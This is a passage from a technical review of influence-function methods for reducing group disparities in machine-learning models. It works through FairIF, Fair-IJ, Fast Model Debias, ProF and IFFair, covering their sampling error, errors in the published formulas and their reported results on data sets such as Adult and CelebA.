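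Taking the absolute value of the measured gap biases it upward. If both groups had a true rate of 0.5, the absolute gap would still average about 0.03 with samples of these sizes. A corrected model with a measured gap of 0.03 may therefore be indistinguishable, on this data, from a model with no true gap.

Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than comparing them on two separate samples. Suppose a correction turns ten refusals in the group of 200 into approvals and changes no other decision. The gap changes by 0.05, with a standard error of only about 0.015, because the 190 people with unchanged decisions add almost no noise.

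Sampling error also affects the influence scores. The disparity gradient m is estimated from the same few people, and every score uses the same vector H⁻¹m. An error in m therefore affects all the scores at once and does not average out when we add up a thousand of them.

### FairIF with less validation data

Wang and colleagues tested how much labelled data *FairIF* needs by repeating the reweighting and retraining with 100%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the validation set. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the groups were men and women:

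| Validation data used | Accuracy | Accuracy difference | Average odds difference | Equal opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected model | 95.41% | 4.54% | 0.2485 | 0.4975 |
| 100% | 95.37% | 3.81% | 0.1220 | 0.3145 |
| 50% | 95.59% | 4.14% | 0.1491 | 0.3981 |
| 25% | 95.31% | 4.85% | 0.1873 | 0.3748 |
| 10% | 93.17% | 5.19% | 0.2219 | 0.4753 |

With 10% of the validation data, the correction lost nearly all its benefit for equal opportunity and lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The accuracy difference was worse than in the uncorrected model with either 25% or 10% of the validation data.

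The likely reason is the small number of blond men, who appear in only 1,749 of the collection's 202,599 images. If a tenth of the 1,749 are in the validation set, it has about 175 images of blond men, and the smallest subset, a tenth of the validation set, has 17 or 18. The standard error of a rate near 0.5 is then about 0.04 with the full validation set and 0.12 with the smallest subset. If the test set also has about 175 images of blond men, the difference between 0.4753 and 0.4975 amounts to about four images.

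The method worked better on FairFace, where the task was to recognise men and the two groups, Black and white people, are similar in size. The equal opportunity difference was 0.0610 without correction, 0.0105 with all the validation data and 0.0298 with a tenth of it. Accuracy still fell by about a percentage point with a tenth of the data.

The CelebA figures can't all be right. Wang and colleagues define the average odds difference as the mean of two gaps, one of which is the equal opportunity difference, so it must be at least half that difference. With the full validation set, the equal opportunity difference is 0.3145, so the average odds difference should be at least 0.157, but the table gives 0.1220. They also tuned the method on each reduced set, so the test doesn't separate the effect of noisy scores from that of noisy tuning. The general decline with less data is believable, but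 the exact sizes are doubtful.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on how much the test gap can exceed the validation gap. One of its terms is 3√(log(2/δ)/2m). Here m is the number of validation examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For 20,000 images and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.029. But most of those images show people without blond hair, who don't affect the true positive rate. The standard error from the 175 blond men alone is larger than 0.029, so the total number of images overstates how precisely the validation set can measure the gap.

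### Reusing one validation set

A correction tends to look better on the data used to design it than on new data. Sattigeri and colleagues use the same validation set to compute the scores and to choose among up to 280 candidate models, which combine 40 values for the number of examples to remove with seven scaling factors.

Validation results are too optimistic partly because the influence scores are computed on the same validation set. If that set happens to include a few unusual people from the smaller group, training examples that affect their predictions get large scores. Removing those examples narrows the gap on the validation set more than it would among other people.

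Choosing the candidate with the lowest measured gap adds to the error. Suppose ten candidates have the same true gap and independent measurement errors of 0.036. The lowest measured gap would be about 0.055 below the true gap on average, so a true gap of 0.10 would be measured as 0.045. Many of the 280 candidates share most of their removed examples, so they are far from independent, and the effect is smaller than it would be with 280 independent candidates. *FairIF* can overfit in another way, because it has one adjustable weight per training example and only two gaps to close.

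Sattigeri and colleagues remove this optimism from their reported gaps by measuring final results on separate test data. They average these results over ten runs on each of two tabular data sets. One of the two, Adult, has a fixed test set, so the variation between runs on Adult reflects changes in the training and validation data but not the sampling error of the test set.

Using one part of the validation data for the scores and another for the choices would make the choices more reliable, but each part would be smaller. Splitting 200 people from the smaller group in half raises the standard error of their rate from 0.035 to 0.05. Repeating the procedure over several splits would recover some of the lost precision.

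### What a sound test requires

To find out whether influence scores really identify the examples that cause a disparity, one can compare retrained models as follows:

1. Set aside test data that play no part in training, scoring or tuning. Getting the standard error of the smaller group's rate down to 0.01 takes about 2,500 people if the rate is near 0.5.
2. Use the validation data to compute the scores and fix the number of examples to remove. Record the predicted change in the gap.
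3. Retrain from the original initialisation without those examples, using several random seeds. Retrain the uncorrected model with the same seeds and training schedule.
4. Retrain again after removing an equal number of random examples, with a new random draw for each seed.
5. Measure the gap in actual decisions, each group's rates and the overall accuracy of every model on the same test people.

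Removing an equal number of examples at random shows how much of the change comes from training on less data. A stricter control also matches the group and outcome of the removed examples. If the influence scores mostly select approved applicants from the larger group, removing random approved applicants from that group might narrow the gap just as much. The lender could then rebalance the data without computing an inverse Hessian-vector product. The stricter control requires group labels for the training data, at least while the test is run.

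If the gap's standard deviation across runs is 0.01, as in the earlier example, ten runs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.0045 for the difference between the two averages. That is small enough to detect a fall of 0.02, but not one of 0.005. There is also sampling error from the choice of people in the test set, which more seeds don't reduce.

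## Correcting the model by editing its parameters

Retraining without a set of harmful examples takes a full training run for each candidate set. A faster correction uses the influence function to estimate how retraining would change the parameters, then applies that change directly.

### The edit that imitates removal

Removing example i from n examples moves the parameters by about H⁻¹g_i/n. For a set U of removed examples, the edit adds these shifts together:

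θ_new = θ + (1/n) Σ H⁻¹g_j, summed over the examples j in U

The inverse Hessian is the same in every term, so one can add up the gradients first and multiply the sum by the inverse Hessian once. A correction then takes two inverse Hessian-vector products, one to score the examples and one to edit the model, no matter how many examples it removes.

In the earlier two-parameter case, 100 of the 1,000 training examples had the gradient (2, −0.5). The edit for removing them is 0.1 × (0.2, −5) = (0.02, −0.5). Its dot product with the disparity gradient, (1, 0.2), is −0.08, so the gap falls from 0.100 to about 0.020. The Newton step predicted that actual removal would take the gap to −0.078, so the edit approximates retraining poorly here but brings the gap closer to zero.

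The parameter edit comes from machine unlearning, a field that began with requests to delete personal data. For privacy, the edited model should match one retrained without the data. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also treats such retraining as the gold standard for how useful a debiased model remains. But someone who only wants a smaller gap between groups can measure that gap directly in the edited model, whether or not retraining would have given the same parameters.

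The edit also raises the training loss, by about ½ΔᵀHΔ for a shift Δ. Here the increase is ½(10 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5²) = 0.0145. Of the shifts that narrow the gap by 0.08, the one that raises the loss least is (−0.016, −0.32), which lies along −H⁻¹m and raises it by only 0.0064. Computing this shift takes one solve with H and no scoring of training examples. The main advantage of working through the examples is identifying records that someone can inspect.

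### Fair-IJ step by step

Sattigeri and colleagues call their method Fair-IJ, after the infinitesimal jackknife. It requires the trained model, its training data and a validation set with group labels:

1. Compute the disparity gradient m on the validation set.
2. Estimate r = H⁻¹m with IHVP-WoodFisher.
3. Score each training example as I_i = −r·g_i.
4. Collect the examples with positive scores and rank them.
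5. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, edit the model as if removing the k highest-scoring examples, and measure its gap on the validation set.
6. If the gap is lower than the previous model's, continue. Otherwise, stop and return the previous model.

The printed algorithm leaves out the minus sign in step 3. Anyone who followed it literally would collect the examples that narrow the gap, so the edit would tend to widen it.

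The stopping rule can also end the loop too early. Removing one example from tens of thousands may not change any validation decisions, in which case the gap stays the same and the loop stops immediately. The experiments avoid this by trying 40 values of k, spread evenly between 0 and 2,000, and seven multipliers for the inverse Hessian-vector product: 0.01, 0.1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. On Adult, the income dataset, 2,000 examples are about 9% of the training set.

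Each candidate needs only predictions on the validation set. For the tabular data, ten runs with one fairness measure took less than two hours, including training the original networks.

The search picks the candidate with the lowest gap and ignores accuracy, so it would select a model that refused everyone. Sattigeri and colleagues tried removing only examples that raise both the disparity and the validation loss, but saw no consistent benefit in early experiments. A simpler safeguard would be to reject any candidate that loses more than, say, one percentage point of validation accuracy.

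### What the guarantee covers

Sattigeri and colleagues prove that removing every example with a positive score minimises the linear estimate of the disparity, but that estimate can fall below zero, which reverses the gap. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients add up to zero, so the scores do too, and the positive scores make up half of the total absolute size. If the average absolute size is 0.8, as in the example above, removing every example with a positive score lowers the estimate by 0.40. A gap of 0.10 would become −0.30, putting the other group ahead by three times the original gap. The theorem still holds, since −0.30 is less than 0.10, but the model is less fair. Even if every prediction is exact, the corrected model is less fair than the original whenever the predicted fall is more than twice the gap.

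Searching over k protects against this because it measures the absolute gap. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* takes another approach, which changes each example's weight by a small amount instead of removing it. The method caps the predicted fall at the current gap and doesn't let the estimated validation loss rise. When neither limit applies, the change in an example's weight is −I_i/2c, where c is the strength of a penalty on large changes. Substituting these weights into the edit gives

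Δ = −(1/2c) H⁻¹FH⁻¹m

where F is the empirical Fisher matrix. If F is close to H, this is the direct step along −H⁻¹m, the one that raises the training loss least.

The cap as printed omits a factor of 1/n that the edit includes. Applied as written, it would stop the edit after closing only 1/n of the gap, so the working code presumably uses a different scale.

The paper compares weighted and all-or-nothing versions of nine unlearning algorithms on logistic regression and small networks. The weighted versions reduced the disparity more in every setting, likely in part because examples that harm fairness are often useful for accuracy. In leave-one-out retraining of a linear model on the Adult dataset, the examples' effects on demographic parity and on test loss had a rank correlation of only −0.11.

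### The missing 1/N and the length of the edit

Sattigeri and colleagues start from a weighted loss, with N for the number of training examples:

(1/N) Σ w_n ℓ(z_n, θ)

Every weight is 1 in ordinary training, and setting a weight to 0 removes the example. At the minimum, (1/N) Σ w_n ∇ℓ(z_n, θ) = 0. Differentiating with respect to w_i, at the point where all the weights are 1, gives

H · ∂θ/∂w_i + g_i/N = 0, so ∂θ/∂w_i = −(1/N) H⁻¹g_i

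The printed formula, −H⁻¹g_i, leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the edit N times too large. In the two-parameter case, the edit would be (20, −500) instead of (0.02, −0.5).

Adult has 21,815 training examples, so even with the smallest multiplier, 0.01, the edit as printed would be 218 times too long. The code may average the removed examples' gradients instead of adding them, as machine-learning software often does by default. The right multiplier would then be k/N, or 0.023 for 500 removals, which is within the search range.

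Sattigeri and colleagues justify the multiplier by noting that the WoodFisher matrix differs from the Hessian by a constant factor. But they choose the value that gives the lowest gap, not the one that best matches retraining, so the search also sets a step size. A low gap after "removing" 500 examples therefore shows that the edit moved the parameters in a useful direction by a useful distance, but retraining without those examples might not have closed the gap.

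The edit's direction may not depend much on curvature either. If the solver returns nearly the same vector it was given, as the IHVP-WoodFisher equations do as printed, the edit is roughly one step of gradient ascent on the loss on the chosen examples, with the multiplier as the learning rate.

### Results of Fair-IJ

Editing a network with one hidden layer of 100 units reduced the demographic parity difference between men and women on Adult from 0.18 to 0.01. On Coverage, a data set on whether Black and white Californians have public health insurance, editing a network of the same size reduced the difference between the two racial groups from 0.22 to 0.01. Sattigeri and colleagues show accuracy for these data sets only in plots, and describe the loss of predictive performance as not substantial. They also found that other fairness methods often balanced accuracy and fairness better when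 they started from the edited model.

The third data set, CivilComments, contains online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. The groups are comments that mention Muslims and all other comments. The headline result is a fall from 0.17 to 0.03, though no row of the paper's tables has this pair of figures. The tables give these results, where balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, and 50 is chance:

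| Model and adapted part | Balanced accuracy before | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, linear classifier | 58.4 | 57.1 | 0.246 | 0.011 |
| BERT, non-linear classifier | 59.3 | 58.6 | 0.261 | 0.008 |
| BERT, 4 trigger tokens | 57.5 | 55.2 | 0.268 | 0.042 |
| BERT, 10 trigger tokens | 58.3 | 56.6 | 0.234 | 0.089 |
| T5, 4 trigger tokens | 59.9 | 55.2 | 0.170 | 0.008 |
| T5, 8 trigger tokens | 59.1 | 56.4 | 0.157 | 0.002 |
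| T5, 10 trigger tokens | 59.3 | 54.9 | 0.158 | 0.004 |

BERT and T5 are pre-trained language models, and trigger tokens are learned vectors added to each comment. With four trigger tokens, T5 lost 4.7 of the 9.9 points by which it beat chance.

For comparison, suppose one kept T5's decision 53% of the time, at random, and otherwise labelled the comment harmless. Every rate of flagging comments would fall to 53% of its old value. Balanced accuracy would again be about 55.2, but the gap would be about 0.09, much worse than Fair-IJ's 0.008. Fair-IJ's advantage is smaller for equalised odds, where it reduced T5's balanced accuracy to 52.8 and the gap from 0.150 to 0.019. The random method would give a gap of about 0.04 at the same balanced accuracy.

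Sattigeri and colleagues also compared Fair-IJ with training under a penalty on the gap. With the non-linear classifier, the penalty gave a gap of 0.054 and a balanced accuracy of 58.2, both worse than Fair-IJ's. With the linear classifier, Fair-IJ's gap of 0.011 was also lower than the penalised model's, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the penalised model's gap is 0.185 in the main table and 0.071 in the appendix for what appears to be the same setting.

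BERT stayed frozen in these experiments. Fair-IJ edited only a classifier on top of it or the trigger tokens, and four tokens amount to about 3,000 numbers. The loss is convex for a linear classifier, and influence estimates work best on convex losses. The results show that a small edit can change a large model's decisions, but they don't test the method on all the parameters of a large network. The trigger-token results for BERT also varied widely between seeds, and with eight tokens the gap averaged 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.069.

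### Fast Model Debiasing

Fair-IJ needs the training data, which may be private or too large to process again. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses pairs of examples that differ in a sensitive attribute. It first measures counterfactual bias, the average change in a model's predicted probability when only a person's sex or race changes.

They then try three edits. The first removes the training examples with the most influence on this bias. The second swaps each of those examples for a counterpart with the other attribute. The third, which they recommend, uses pairs from a small external data set:

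θ_new = θ + Σ H⁻¹(∇ℓ(c_i) − ∇ℓ(c̄_i))

Here c_i is an example that fits the bias, such as a high-earning man, and c̄_i is the same record with the sex changed. The edit makes the model fit c_i less closely and c̄_i more closely. Swapping the two reverses that pair's contribution to the edit. A data set that contained every pair in both orders would produce no edit, so someone has to know the direction of the bias.

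The external examples were never in the training set, so this edit doesn't remove anything. It is fast mostly because it doesn't score the training examples. On coloured digits, the third edit took 0.06 seconds and the first took 37, with similar accuracy and bias. The printed formulas omit 1/n, as Fair-IJ's do. Chen and colleagues apply the correction repeatedly, for up to 252 iterations on Adult, so it works more like a short training run than a single estimate of the effect of removing examples.

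They edited only the last layer in their main experiments, and report these results:

| Task | Accuracy before | After | Counterfactual bias before | After | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.40% | 81.89% | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| Adult, race | 84.57% | 83.80% | 0.0089 | 0.0013 | 2.5 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 94.90% | 93.41% | 0.4211 | 0.0717 | 191 |
| CelebA, attractiveness | 77.42% | 80.99% | 0.3695 | 0.1273 | 187 |

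The most impressive result is for blond hair, where accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47% to 87%. The best competing method reached 84% and took eight hours. Because the photographs have no exact counterfactuals, Chen and colleagues paired each one with a similar photograph of a person of the opposite sex with the same label. On Adult, by contrast, removing an already small sex bias lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

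Chen and colleagues took the external examples from the test sets, so these examples closely resembled the evaluation data. Pairs from another source might work less well.

A low counterfactual bias doesn't imply a small group disparity. In a separate test with logistic regression on Adult, the edited model had a counterfactual bias of 0.002 between men and women but a demographic parity difference of 0.14. Changing the recorded sex hardly affected its predictions, but other features still differed between men and women.

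Choosing examples by their influence on a group disparity didn't give the best results either. On coloured digits, an edit aimed at demographic parity reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.59 to 0.40. An edit aimed at counterfactual bias reduced it to 0.15 and had higher accuracy. In this data set, the colour of most digits indicates their label, so pairs that break the link between colour and label directly address the cause of the gap.

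Editing more layers had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues tested this on digits whose colour matched their label in 99% of training images:

| Layers edited | Parameters | Accuracy | Counterfactual bias | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.34% | 0.4931 | – |
| Last | 1,000 | 71.19% | 0.2757 | 4 |
| Last two | 11,000 | 74.18% | 0.3134 | 433 |
| Last three | 21,000 | 61.45% | 0.2949 | 496 |

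They suggest that influence estimates are less accurate across several layers, which would explain why the edit does worse with three layers despite having more parameters to work with. Restricting the edit to the last layer may therefore be safer as well as faster.

The results on language models were weaker. The share of cases in which GPT-2 preferred a stereotype, ideally 50%, fell from 62.65% to 60.42% for gender but rose from 58.90% to 60.42% for race. The edited model's stereotype and language scores are both identical for gender and race, so one row may contain a copying error.

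### An edit with the right length

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining*, include the factor 1/n. They edit the last layer of LoRA adapters in a film recommender built on the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1.

They choose which examples to remove by learning a number m_k between 0 and 1 for each of about 6,500 candidates, so as to minimise the average of

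m_k(−a I_k + b ℓ_k + c)

Here ℓ_k is the example's training loss, and a, b and c set the importance of fairness, accuracy and removing few examples. This expression is linear in m_k, so m_k does not need to be learned. It is best to remove example k if a I_k is greater than b ℓ_k + c, and keep it otherwise. The accuracy term raises the threshold for removing examples with a high loss, which include many mislabelled ones.

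The correction took 1.5 hours, compared with 35 for the original recommender. But the demographic parity difference between men and women in the top five recommendations fell only from 0.1551 to 0.1550. The gap in how often the top 20 included the film the user actually watched next fell from 0.0093 to 0.0058. In a second test, where the prompt stated the user's gender, this gap rose from 0.0007 to 0.0050.

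These changes involve very few people. The test had 5,000 cases, and total hits in the top 20 rose from 168 to 170 in the first test. If a quarter of the cases were women's, a change of four hits among them would move the gap by 0.0032.

Li and colleagues report that the edited model performs almost the same as a retrained one, but the original model does too, so this is weak evidence that the edit is accurate. The small difference between the original and retrained models does suggest that removing a modest share of the data may change a large model very little. Fair-IJ has larger effects, perhaps largely because it allows a longer step.

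### Repair with guarantees

None of these edits guarantees a fairer model. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) adapts certified unlearning to graph models, but such certificates bound the difference between an edited model and a retrained one, not the gap between groups.

ProF, the repair method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), starts with 100 training records. For each one, it provably guarantees that the repaired model gives the same decision to everyone who differs from that record only in sensitive attributes. The guarantee can also cover people who differ slightly in another feature, such as by one working hour a week.

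ProF first computes a range for every unit in the network, covering the unit's values for all these similar people. If two units that feed the last layer each lie between 0 and 14, and the model's score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, the score lies between −1.8 and 1. The model approves anyone with a score of zero or more, so it might approve some of these people and reject others. Changing both weights from −0.1 to −1/28 raises the lowest possible score to zero, so the model is guaranteed to approve all of them.

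The full method works in two stages:

1. Train the earlier layers for 200 steps to narrow these ranges, while keeping the ordinary loss low on up to 500 training records.
2. Find the smallest change to the last layer that makes the whole range of scores positive or the whole range negative for each of the 100 records.

The second stage is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each record has a variable, either 0 or 1, that determines whether its scores are negative or positive. ProF uses bounds that track how the units depend on the same inputs. Treating each unit's range separately would force unnecessarily large changes, because the units can't all reach their extremes at once.

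Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four tabular data sets. Before repair, an average of 9.2% of the people in the 100 records received a different decision from someone similar to them. After repair, none did. Across the full data sets, the share fell from 10.6% to 0.4%, though the proof doesn't cover records outside the 100. Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points on average, and a repair took 18 seconds.

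This guarantee is stronger than Fair-IJ's theorem because it applies to the repaired network instead of a linear approximation. But it concerns individuals rather than groups. A lender could give the same decision to any two applicants who differ only in sex and still approve far more men, because men and women differ in income or occupation. A model that refuses every applicant would also satisfy the guarantee.

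Ma and colleagues point to two other methods that repair group disparities, NeuFair and AutoRIC. NeuFair offers statistical guarantees, which suit group disparities because a disparity is an average over a population. Measuring the gap on new people once the edit is final can give a similar assurance for Fair-IJ or Fast Model Debiasing.

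## Correcting the model by changing its data and retraining

Retraining takes longer than editing the parameters, but it depends less on the influence scores being accurate. In an edit such as Fair-IJ's, an error in the inverse Hessian directly affects the new parameters. With retraining, the scores are used only to choose which training records to change, and ordinary training finds the new parameters. Measuring the retrained model's gap will show if the choice was bad.

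### Choosing weights with a linear programme

Li and Liu retrain on the weighted loss

Σ (1 − w_i) ℓ(z_i, θ)

where w_i is the share of its weight that example i loses. A share of 0 leaves the example alone, and a share of 1 removes it. They choose the shares by linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear expression subject to linear limits. Write f_i for the predicted fall in the gap M from removing example i, which is I_i/n, and u_i for the predicted rise in validation loss. The programme is to

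minimise Σ w_i, subject to Σ w_i f_i = M, Σ w_i u_i ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ w_i ≤ 1

It therefore takes away as little weight as possible while closing the whole predicted gap without raising the predicted loss. Suppose the gap is 0.0020 and four examples could narrow it:

| Example | Predicted fall in gap | Predicted change in loss | Share of weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0010 | +0.0004 | 78% |
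| B | 0.0008 | −0.0001 | 100% |
| C | 0.0006 | −0.0003 | 70% |
| D | 0.0001 | −0.0005 | 0% |

Removing A, B and a third of C would also close the gap, with slightly less weight removed, but it would raise the loss by 0.0002, whereas the programme's solution leaves the loss unchanged.

Only two of the four shares are fractions, and there would normally be no more than two even with thousands of examples. A programme with two constraints, besides the limits on each share, always has a best solution with at most two fractional shares, and standard solvers normally return one. So in practice Li and Liu's method mostly deletes chosen records, although they describe it as a soft reduction of weights.

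When no choice of shares can close the whole gap, the method uses the shares that give the largest predicted reduction while removing at most a set fraction of the total weight. Li and Liu set this limit at 2% or 10%.

The final version also lets the user aim to close only part of the gap, or require the predicted loss to fall. Li and Liu tune both targets on validation data and must retrain the model for every setting they try. For logistic regression on Adult, they chose to aim for closing half of the gap for equal opportunity and a fifth of it for demographic parity. These targets may be low partly because summing the influences of individual examples often understates the effect of removing many examples together, as Koh and colleagues found.

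### What "no utility cost" means

The claim in Li and Liu's title rests on their theorem that some reduction in weights lowers the estimated disparity without raising the estimated loss. The proof has four steps:

1. If the gradients of the disparity and the validation loss don't lie along the same line, some shift in the parameters lowers the first without raising the second.
2. If the training gradients span parameter space, some set of weight changes produces that shift.
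3. Some of those changes may be increases. But the training gradients add up to zero at a minimum, so taking the same weight from every example has no predicted effect. Taking enough from all of them turns every increase into a decrease.
4. Shrinking all the changes by the same factor ensures that no example loses more than its full weight.

The last step also shrinks the improvement, so the theorem guarantees that the estimated disparity can fall but not by how much. The estimates are also linear, so they predict almost no increase in validation loss near its minimum, where the gradient is close to zero. A large enough shift will still raise the loss because of the curvature.

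Li and Liu acknowledge that demographic parity can still reduce accuracy, since it can rule out a perfect model. In Adult, for example, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so a model that classified everyone correctly would violate demographic parity.

The experiments used Adult and three smaller tabular data sets, covering criminal reoffending (COMPAS), crime rates in communities, and credit risk. In most comparisons, the disparity fell while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and in a few cases accuracy fell slightly. Most competing methods lost more accuracy for the same reduction in disparity.

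Li and Liu also checked their scores by retraining logistic regression on Adult. For 500 randomly chosen records, the predicted effects of removal closely matched the real ones. For sets of 250 records, the correlation was still high but the errors were larger.

The evidence for neural networks is narrower. Li and Liu used two-layer networks, computed influence for only the last layer, and retrained only that layer. This keeps the loss convex, so their test avoids the main reasons influence estimates fail in deep networks.

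### FairIF's least-squares weights

Wang and colleagues change the weights of nearly all the training examples. If a_i and b_i are example i's influences on the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, and g₁ and g₂ are the current gaps, they choose weight changes ε_i that minimise

(g₁ + Σ a_iε_i)² + (g₂ + Σ b_iε_i)² + λ‖ε‖

They then retrain the model, giving each example a weight of 1/n + ε_i. The last term penalises the length of the vector of changes, and λ here sets the strength of that penalty, not the damping.

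For a single gap g and a small penalty, the best change is proportional to an example's influence. As a share of the original weight 1/n, it is about

−g a_i / (average of a²)

Suppose the gap is 0.1 and the influences have a typical size of 0.8. An example with an influence of 0.8 then loses an eighth of its weight. If the gap is 0.5, the same example loses five eighths, and any example with an influence above 1.28 gets a negative weight. Training would then push up the loss on that example. The printed objective doesn't prevent this, whereas Li and Liu limit the shares partly to avoid it.

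The penalty does little to limit the changes. When there is one gap to correct, the penalty leaves a predicted gap of λ/(2‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean norm of the vector of influences. With 10,000 examples whose influences have a typical size of 0.8, ‖a‖ is 80. At λ = 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used on images, the predicted gap after correction would be 0.0006. Any large gap that remains after retraining must therefore come mostly from errors in the estimates, the surrogate or the validation data.

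### FairIF on photographs

The main tests used ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA and men in FairFace. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity difference:

| Method | FairFace accuracy | FairFace gap | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 86.68% | 0.0610 | 95.41% | 0.4975 |
| CFair | 86.72% | 0.0358 | 95.11% | 0.3520 |
| DOMIND | 86.69% | 0.0172 | 94.88% | 0.3475 |
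| ARL | 86.59% | 0.0125 | 95.08% | 0.4108 |
| FairSMOTE | 86.42% | 0.0267 | 95.26% | 0.3872 |
| FairIF | 86.63% | 0.0105 | 95.37% | 0.3145 |

FairIF had the smallest gap on both data sets and lost almost no accuracy. This is a strong result because CFair, DOMIND and FairSMOTE use group labels for the training set, while FairIF needs them only for validation. But its lead over DOMIND on CelebA amounts to about six photographs if the test set has around 175 blond men. The corrected model also still has a gap of 0.31, far larger than we would expect from the linear estimate.

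Wang and colleagues looked at the photographs whose weights rose or fell the most. In CelebA, weights rose for photographs of men with blond or white hair and fell for photographs of blond women. In FairFace, they rose for photographs of people with darker skin and fell for photographs of people with lighter skin. Much of the correction therefore resembles an ordinary rebalancing of groups. FairSMOTE, which balances the data by group and outcome, left larger gaps, so the individual scores may add something beyond rebalancing. A better comparison would keep each group's total weight the same and shuffle the individual weights within each group.

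Results were less consistent for networks that started from ImageNet weights. On FairFace, the equal opportunity difference fell by 67% with ResNet-18, 78% with ResNet-34 and 50% with ResNet-50. On CelebA, it fell by only 24%, 8% and 10%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.4% in all six cases.

Wang and colleagues also built three versions of MNIST with red and blue backgrounds as the two groups. One version made one colour rare, another linked colour to whether the digit was odd or even, and the third made even digits rare. With three small networks tested on each version, FairIF raised accuracy in all nine cases and reduced the equal opportunity difference in eight. The largest fall was from 0.030 to 0.003, in the version that linked colour to the digit. In the ninth case, the difference rose from 0.001 to 0.003.

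### Problems in FairIF's published details

The appendix describes running LiSSA on the sum of all the training gradients. This sum is nearly zero at a minimum of the training loss, so the result would be too. Even away from a minimum, the calculation would give the combined influence of all the examples, which doesn't help choose a separate weight for each. The working code presumably does something else, such as running LiSSA on the disparity gradient.

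The results on Adult are also doubtful. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 69.76% for the uncorrected logistic regression, but always predicting the lower income would be right about 75% of the time, because 11,208 of the 45,222 records belong to people earning more than $50,000. In *IFFair*, logistic regression on the same data reaches 83%. The 69.76% might be balanced accuracy, but Wang and colleagues do not describe it that way.

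With that caution, the tabular tests do allow a comparison with Li and Liu's method. These are the equal opportunity differences:

| Method | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.303 | 0.041 | 0.220 |
| Li and Liu | 0.268 | 0.107 | 0.163 |
| FairIF | 0.265 | 0.024 | 0.218 |

Neither method is clearly better. Li and Liu's works much better on COMPAS but more than doubles the gap on German Credit, which has only 1,000 records. The two are almost equal on Adult.

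Wang and colleagues left Li and Liu's method out of the photograph tests because it would have taken too much computation. Computing two inverse Hessian-vector products instead of inverting the Hessian explicitly would avoid this problem. The linear programme has only two constraints, so it is easy to solve even for a large training set.

### IFFair's two variants

*IFFair* predicts how removing each example would change the total loss of the privileged and unprivileged groups. It then uses one of two rules:

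- **Uniform:** select examples whose removal should lower the unprivileged group's loss and raise the privileged group's. Give them all the same new weight, between 0 and 1. Choose the weight that gives the lowest total of several disparities, each divided by its original value, without losing more than a set share of accuracy.
- **Diverse:** select examples whose removal should help the unprivileged group more than the privileged one. Choose a separate weight for each with a linear programme, which has one target for fairness and one for loss.

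The second rule's programme also has only two constraints, so nearly every selected example will either keep its full weight or lose all of it, even though the paper presents the rule as a way to adjust each example by the right amount.

The paper says that setting both targets to 1 imposes no constraints, which is also inconsistent with the printed formula. In that formula, a fairness target of 1 forces the removal of every selected example, and a target of 0 has no effect.

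The tests cover seven tabular data sets and four measures: demographic parity, the gap in false positive rates, equalised odds, and the accuracy difference. With logistic regression, the uniform variant cut the disparity by more than half in 17 of the 28 combinations of data set and measure, and the diverse variant did so in 19. The paper reports that no disparity increased.

Some of the accuracy results are hard to interpret. On LSAC, a data set of law students, the diverse variant raised logistic regression's accuracy from 71% to 78%. But the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell from 0.87 to 0.83. A neural network on the same data reaches 91% accuracy, so the logistic regression probably predicted the rarer outcome too often at first. Predicting the common outcome more often would then raise accuracy even if the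 model got worse at ranking people.

### IFFair with a neural network

*IFFair* also tests the diverse variant on a small neural network, using the influence on the last layer only. All 28 disparities fell, but only 10 fell by more than half, and 4 of those were on German Credit, the smallest data set. The area under the ROC curve fell by 0.003 to 0.029 on all seven data sets.

A useful comparison is with a much simpler method, which weights each example in inverse proportion to how common its combination of group and outcome is. The table shows the equalised odds difference, averaged over the two gaps, and accuracy:

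| Data | Gap: uncorrected | Frequency weights | IFFair | Accuracy: uncorrected | Frequency weights | IFFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.8% |
| German Credit | 0.196 | 0.428 | 0.052 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 79.0% |
| LSAC | 0.160 | 0.133 | 0.124 | 90.6% | 77.1% | 90.7% |
| Adult | 0.202 | 0.109 | 0.142 | 84.2% | 80.3% | 84.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.282 | 0.076 | 0.118 | 62.0% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
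| Communities | 0.369 | 0.224 | 0.277 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 79.5% |
| MEPS | 0.203 | 0.098 | 0.067 | 85.2% | 78.5% | 85.2% |

The simple weights, which use no influence scores, gave a smaller gap than IFFair on three of the seven data sets, including Adult. IFFair's clearest advantage is in accuracy. It lost at most 1.5 percentage points, whereas the simple weights lost up to 13.5.

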